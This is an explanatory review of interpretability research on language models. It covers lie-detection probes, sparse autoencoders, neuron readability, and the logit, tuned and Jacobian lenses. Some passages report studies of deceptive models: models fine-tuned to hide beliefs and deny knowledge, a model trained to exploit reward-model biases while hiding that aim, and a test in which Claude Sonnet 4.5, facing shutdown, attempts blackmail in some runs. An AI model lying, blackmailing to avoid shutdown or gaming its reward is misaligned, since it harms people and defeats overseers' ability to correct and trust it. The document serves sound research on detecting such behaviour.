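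A long conversation can have a similar effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed pre-written role-play to a Gemma model, including one in which the AI ends up describing itself as a god. The directions for factual and non-factual answers stayed roughly stable for general questions but flipped for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that false answers looked factual. The probe's output would be the same whether the model had taken on the character's beliefs or was representing what would count as true within the story.

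According to the review in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), truth probes transfer poorly to new datasets and are sensitive even to paraphrases and typos, but training them on several datasets together helps somewhat.

### Lies and the words that go with them

Most recent work calls a statement a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model may believe a false answer it gives, so a lie detector needs to detect when what the model asserts differs from what it believes.

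*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. One of the benchmark's own probes had an AUROC of 0.12 on these responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which means it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

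A high score on this dataset would not prove much either. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest.

They first tried persona directions, which come from asking a model to play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. At Llama's middle layer, these directions did no better on the identical replies than random directions might, so they had mostly been responding to the wording.

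Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after each question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The two sets also differed in style, enough for a text classifier to tell them apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

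The labels in such tests may be wrong. To study lying, researchers often fine-tune a model to hide something and label its denials as lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, object that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex, without any belief. They examined seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. If a model isn't lying, a detector that finds no lie is correct, but the test counts its answer as an error.

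Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought. When one translates a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then does so. The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

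Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The probe on the answer still had some signal on the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.75. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary answers, and that threshold was evidently in the wrong place. The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt told the original models to hide the user's gender, the probe on the answer was already near chance, so it seems to be bad at detecting this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

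The first of these probes follows a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. A model trained against a detector that reads its activations can also make that detector fail, and Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained this way.

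The best detector in Cooney and colleagues' experiments was another language model, which read the chain of thought instead of activations and scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This result is partly circular, because they had used the same chain of thought to decide which responses were lies. They needed some such method to label the lies, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect lies. A model that reasons in vectors would not provide this text for either the detector or the labels.

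## Splitting activations into a dictionary of features

Training a probe requires choosing a property in advance, and in the Othello experiments the first choice was wrong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns without labels or a chosen property. It splits each activation into a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction, or feature, stands for. The method assumes that networks use superposition, storing more concepts than an activation has numbers.

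### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, but the network has to record whether a text is French, whether it is legal and whether it is a question. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

f₁ = (1, 0)  f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with the concept's direction as the weights. If French is the only concept present, the activation is (1, 0), and the reading is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The −0.5 readings are interference, which arises because the directions are not perpendicular. Setting negative readings to zero removes the interference and leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

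If the text is both French and legal, the activation is f₁ + f₂, or (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right two concepts at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. This arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

Larger activations have room for many more concepts, because the number of directions that fit with small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√d. When k other concepts are active at full strength, their overlaps add up to interference of about √(k/d). The residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so 20 other active concepts would cause interference of about 0.09, and 500 would cause about 0.47.

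Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the superposition hypothesis as an equation:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation, the f's are the directions of the network's concepts, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. The a's are the concepts' strengths, which are never negative and mostly zero.

### Learning the dictionary and naming its features

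A researcher has only the activations, so an SAE has to learn both the directions and the strengths. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second half rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions d₁ to dₘ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector c:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

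Training adjusts all the weights, including the directions, to reduce the average of this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is needed because different sets of strengths can reconstruct the same activation equally well. In the plane, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ is zero, so the activation (1, 0) equals both f₁ and 6f₁ + 5f₂ + 5f₃. The strengths total 1 in the first case and 16 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which uses a single concept.

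The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a concept's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9. Some newer designs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number at each position, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps a fixed average number per position across a batch. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a typical position.

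There are too many features to name by hand. Korznikov and colleagues used the standard automated method, in which a language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of the language model then receives the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

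A description based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when the test used only randomly chosen text fragments, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. One alternative treated each entry of the residual stream as a feature, but these entries were no more interpretable than random directions, which is expected if the axes of the residual stream are close to arbitrary.

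### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) brought the method wide attention and argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic's researchers split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A blinded evaluator rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14.

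In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, and found millions of features. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* reports that a single feature could respond to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to features for other places in San Francisco. When Anthropic raised this feature far above its normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. OpenAI built a dictionary for GPT-4, and Google published a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

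These dictionaries left out a good deal of what the models used. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a single layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers made the damage look small by reporting only the rise in loss, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0 because low losses are harder to reach.

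Neel Nanda, who led the work on linear probes for Othello, replied that converting to computing power reliably is hard, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Another commenter, leogao, mostly agreed with Bushnaq but wanted to also judge SAEs by how well people can explain when each feature activates.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations and gave each one the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

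When all the true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types found almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), yet their reconstructions captured about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

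The artificial activations in this test were very crowded, with interference of about 0.45 by the √(k/d) estimate. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at a time, which gives an estimate of only 0.14. With a well-chosen penalty, their SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly. SAEs can evidently work when features are sparse enough, but we don't know how crowded a real model's activations are. Korznikov and colleagues expect real features to be harder to recover because they are correlated.

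### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network has one definite set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same network should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the SAEs' starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

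Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many were not noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

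The overlap also depends on the SAE's design. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the penalty and fewer features found that dictionaries shared more than 90% of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Some researchers had hoped for a complete list because it might let them establish that a model will never lie. But a dictionary with no feature for deception is only weak evidence that the model has none, since a different seed might have produced one. The network may still have a definite set of features even though the seeds disagree, since the artificial test had such a set and most of the SAEs missed it.

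### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether interpretability scores depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations of these randomized networks. A language model named a sample of 100 features from each SAE and tested the names. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

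A likely explanation is that text itself has sparse structure, and a random network preserves it. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. Heap and colleagues found that, with three concepts in two dimensions, this sparse structure survived a random network with a nonlinear step and became somewhat clearer.

Most features of the random networks detected single tokens. One responded to "small", and another to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The automatic description of the "Stark" feature was about people or entities with authority over something. This invented meaning shows how automatic naming can make a simple feature look abstract.

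In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions, while features in the random models did not become more varied. The average score does not capture this difference, so Heap and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the score, not as evidence that SAEs fail on trained models. They also mention a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random networks, and researchers could check those features against the board.

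*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such findings to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many locations that some matched by chance.

A dictionary with tens of thousands of features creates many chances to make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by leaving the language model intact and making the dictionary random instead. In the strictest version, they fixed the directions at random values while the encoder learned to use them. In a looser version, they let training change each direction but kept its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

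The looser SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and the single feature that best matched a concept identified it with 69% accuracy, compared with 72%. In a third test, where the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, the researchers copied selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city.

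This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears. If a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 36% of its squared length can still come from training, so these dictionaries were only partly random. When the directions could not change, one type of SAE captured 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and another scored at most 0.62 on the editing test. The editing test also involves training a selection of which features to copy, and with so many features available, a good selection may make up for poor directions. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, and suggest that new SAEs should have to beat these baselines clearly.

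### Dictionaries against simple probes

If SAE features are the concepts that a network uses, they should be useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by training some probes on features and others directly on activations. They chose four difficult conditions in which they expected features to help: few examples, one rare class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The probes trained on features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it shifted its work away from SAEs.

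Kenny Peng and colleagues give the main reply in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts has little need for a dictionary, because a probe can learn the best direction for detecting them. A dictionary could help find concepts that nobody thought to label. In Othello, for instance, it might have suggested "mine" and "theirs" to researchers who were looking for black and white. This defence is reasonable, and the comparisons with probes don't refute it, but any concept found this way remains a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it.

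Both methods usually assume that a direction has one meaning and that a larger activation along it means more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples in common language models. He trained a single vector that made the model perform four different tasks when added to the activations at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one. Because he searched for such vectors, the result doesn't show that ordinary activations behave this way. But it does mean that turning a feature up, as Anthropic did with the bridge, may have effects that can't be predicted from the feature's name.

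### Are single neurons readable already?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought neurons were unreadable, but Cammarata now argues that they misread the evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the example that introduced superposition, a car detector in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination of these neurons, but Cammarata now says that none do.

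He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and training data. This made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that small networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, small networks should have had the most confusing neurons instead.

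The evidence for language models is less complete. Cammarata estimates from what activates each neuron that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. But a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model that read a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is usually unrelated to the description. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons combine unrelated concepts.

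Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% concerns what a neuron adds at one time, not everything that activates it, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel would count against his estimate but not theirs. Both figures still suggest that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

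When Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8% of neurons, inneratom-ai points out, they left another group of neurons switched on for every token. If that group is counted, they kept about 18%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on, and suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on unexpected behaviour, where interpretability is most useful.

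The case for dictionaries depends partly on where researchers apply them. Anthropic built its 2023 dictionary from neuron values, but a dictionary is less necessary there if the neurons are already readable. Many later SAEs are applied to the residual stream, where the individual entries mean little. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need to compress information and the interference would be too large if superposition occurred everywhere.

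Neurons offer another way to split up the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's value. The neurons' total contribution is therefore a sum of the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. The fixed vectors are part of the model, so this dictionary doesn't depend on the seed of a second network. But the sum is long. In inneratom-ai's test, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token across all layers, whereas an SAE describes one layer with a few hundred features at most.

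A particular behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

In practical tests by Shone and Dunlap, neurons had some of the same limits as SAE features. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task for which nobody can supply labels in advance.

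## Reading a model's unspoken words with lenses

A lens describes an activation with tokens from the model's own vocabulary. For an activation that represents a spider, it might list "spider", "web" and "legs". Unlike with an SAE, nobody has to study a feature's strongest examples and label it. However, a lens can show only what single tokens express.

### Scoring words before the last layer

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the model's last step, from final vector to token probabilities, and applies it to the activation h at an earlier layer:

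logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W holds the output weights, one row per token, and norm is the normalisation step. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies this to a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At first the top tokens are fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". The tokens "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

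Logit lens readings from earlier layers are often garbled because different layers can store the same concept along different directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output weights are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "Tuesday". If a middle layer stores "spider" along (0, 1) and later layers move it to (1, 0), the lens gives "Tuesday" at the middle layer.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this representational drift. In one of their examples, the logit lens gave no sensible reading of the model GPT-Neo before layer 21. Their tuned lens corrects for the drift with a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

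tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b until the result is as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the two-number example, training could produce an A that swaps the two entries. On the GPT-Neo text, the tuned lens gave readable predictions in the early layers too.

But a lens that learns to predict the output may, like a powerful probe, work out the answer itself before the model has reached it. Anthropic researchers found this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026). One of their prompts required the model to think of Mars to answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and never ranked "Mars" first. In the first third of the layers, almost everything the tuned lens added to the logit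 lens came from b, which is the same for every text.

### Measuring what a small change does

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects the model's later output, without learning to predict anything.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector for a tiny change in one number of the activation. The final vector can be at the same position t as the activation or at any later position t′, because attention carries information forward. The lens uses the average of these tables for each layer ℓ:

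J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

The average runs over every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text like the model's training data. Averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to output from how the model uses that direction in one passage. In this invented example, a researcher makes the same small change in three passages and records its effect on the scores of three tokens.

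| Passage about | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cleaning an attic | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A pet shop | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the first passage, the change mainly promotes "eight" because the model is about to give a number. Averaged across passages, it promotes "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual last step:

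J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

If J leaves its input unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that computing J takes one forward pass per passage and one backward pass for each number in the final vector, but this only has to be done once per model. The J-lens needed only ten passages to beat the other two lenses. On the Gemma prompt in *J-Space*, "spiders" was the J-lens's top token from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens showed any spider token.

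Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each required a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations, and larger on the other four sets. It was also the worst at predicting the next token, which the researchers consider an advantage.

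*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains reviews by outside experts, published by Anthropic. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, attributes most of the J-lens's measured lead to the fact that it counts later tokens. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already looks up basketball at the token "Jordan". It would rarely write "basketball" right after "Jordan", but it may well do so a few words later.

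### The J-space

Multiplying W by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called a J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with enough of these vectors one could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many a sum may contain. Their J-space, which they compare to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, consists of every vector of the form

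a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

where the v's are J-lens vectors, the strengths a are never negative, and k is usually at most 25. This resembles an SAE's reconstruction, except that the directions come from the model's own derivatives and already have names. The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum, and the remainder is whatever that sum leaves out.

The limit of 25 comes from a measurement on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments. The researchers kept adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. The median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle ones. Many of these vectors stand for related words, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any comma, and one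 or two at any single layer.

At that limit, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions captured. *J-Space* points out that this percentage is not a share of the dimensions, and that variation doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal, but the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become one with 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant", with everything outside those two directions unchanged.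 After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to use the animal to work out the number. If the swap had instead inserted the answer directly, because the "ant" vector contained a little of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Similarly, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top result was 21 at first, 42 some layers later and 49 only near the end.

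A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. When researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly beforehand, and swaps of number words were the least reliable. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens.

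Another test compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways, which gave them a direction for it without using the lens. Typically, only 10% to 15% of that direction's variation lay in the J-space. The researchers then swapped concepts along different parts of these directions in 90 two-step prompts.

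| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 6% |

Holding the J-space fixed removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder worked mostly by causing later layers to put the new concept into the J-space.

Some of the J-space's influence on the model's output follows from how the researchers defined it. They chose the J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says, so changing them should change what the model reports when asked to name something it has in mind. The leg-counting result is more informative, because the "spider" vector is defined as the one that makes the model more likely to say "spider", and nothing in that definition requires it to affect the number of legs the model gives.

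### What the model can do without it

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when it contains the relevant fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The pattern was almost the same across eight passages.

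In other cases the J-space doesn't contain the fact at all. To break lines of text at a consistent width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 did this well on eleven passages, yet almost no numbers appeared in the lens, so someone watching it would have had no sign that the model was counting. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65".

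The researchers also removed much of the J-space at once. They deleted each activation's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors, at every position and over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten tokens the unaltered model was most likely to write next, so that the deletion would not simply prevent it from giving its answer.

This brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero when applied over the widest range of layers. Performance on analogies, summaries, translations, short-answer trivia and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller model Haiku 4.5. Performance was almost unaffected on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judgments of sentiment and grammar, and questions whose answer could be copied from a passage. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less than the answers to two-step questions.

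These results suggest that the J-space matters for reasoning, but the deletion might have damaged the model's choice of words more than its reasoning. Performance held up on tasks where the model chooses or copies an answer, and fell on tasks where it has to produce its own words. However, on school maths problems, the model did much better after the deletion when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This counts against the word-choice explanation, because writing out the steps takes many more words. According to the researchers, the written steps replace results that the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

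### The same word for different things

Lenses would be most useful for finding thoughts that a model doesn't mention. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's emails and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "survival" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then called the situation a test in its written reasoning in only 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

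Nanda's review accepts that the effect is probably real but objects that the deletion may have partly stopped the model from writing such words. A model that has written "this is a test" will act on that sentence, so the experiment can't separate what the model recognised from what it wrote.

The J-lens gave a more striking result on a different model, whose training had led it to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's replies, the lens repeatedly showed "reward" and "bias", even on ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden aim. The researchers also tried the logit lens on the trained model in two settings, and it showed neither word in either one. Nanda was impressed, but warns that this kind of training can make a model represent the subject of the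 training all the time, which would make it easier to catch than a model with a hidden aim of its own.

A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are connected, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In the blackmail test, "fake" seems to refer to the situation. In another transcript it refers to search results that someone had fabricated, and in a third to a software bug that the model was about to invent. A monitor that searched for "fake" would flag all three, though the model was being deceived in one and planning to deceive in another. Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where the top tokens made no sense, and have not measured how common these are. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, then test them by other means.

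### Repeating the work on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages. They reproduced the results on prompts in several languages and on misspelt words. When they swapped the item the model had selected to name, the effect was weak but in the expected direction. The boundaries between groups of layers were less clear than in Claude.

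This replication supports the central claim better than it supports the details. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may have been too closely related for the test to separate the two steps, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which the team thinks could be due to its own errors or to a weaker model.

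It is also unclear how much the Jacobian adds to the older logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations* says that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whose criticisms *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises, doubts that the new method deserves such prominence. In a test on the Italian model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the J-lens detected slightly more of the tokens the model was suppressing than the logit lens did at every depth. In the band where both lenses did best, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21.

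### Concepts without a token

The J-lens can show only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens showed only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 common words, using the model's average activation just before each word would come. This lens found "blackmail", and it read concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones. But someone has to choose its words in advance, and it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

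Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one for "what does it mean". Nanda's team saw these tokens in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and unclear sentences. The model usually recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team pushed its activations away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The results are preliminary, and simply deleting the tokens had little effect. If the effect is real, Claude may well do something similar when it reads an ambiguous sentence, but the J-lens could not show it without a token for the phrase.

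The empty readings in the first third of the layers may mean that the model represents nothing there that could be put into words, or that the average derivative is a poor guide over so many layers. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a modified lens, the R-Lens, that gives cleaner readings in earlier layers, so the method probably causes at least some of the empty readings.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) identifies a more basic problem. A Jacobian covers changes in every direction, including directions in which ordinary text never moves the activations. Two models could behave identically on all ordinary text but respond differently to changes in those directions, which would give them different J-lenses. Part of a reading may therefore reflect behaviour that never occurs in use. The paper proposes keeping only the directions in which real activations vary.

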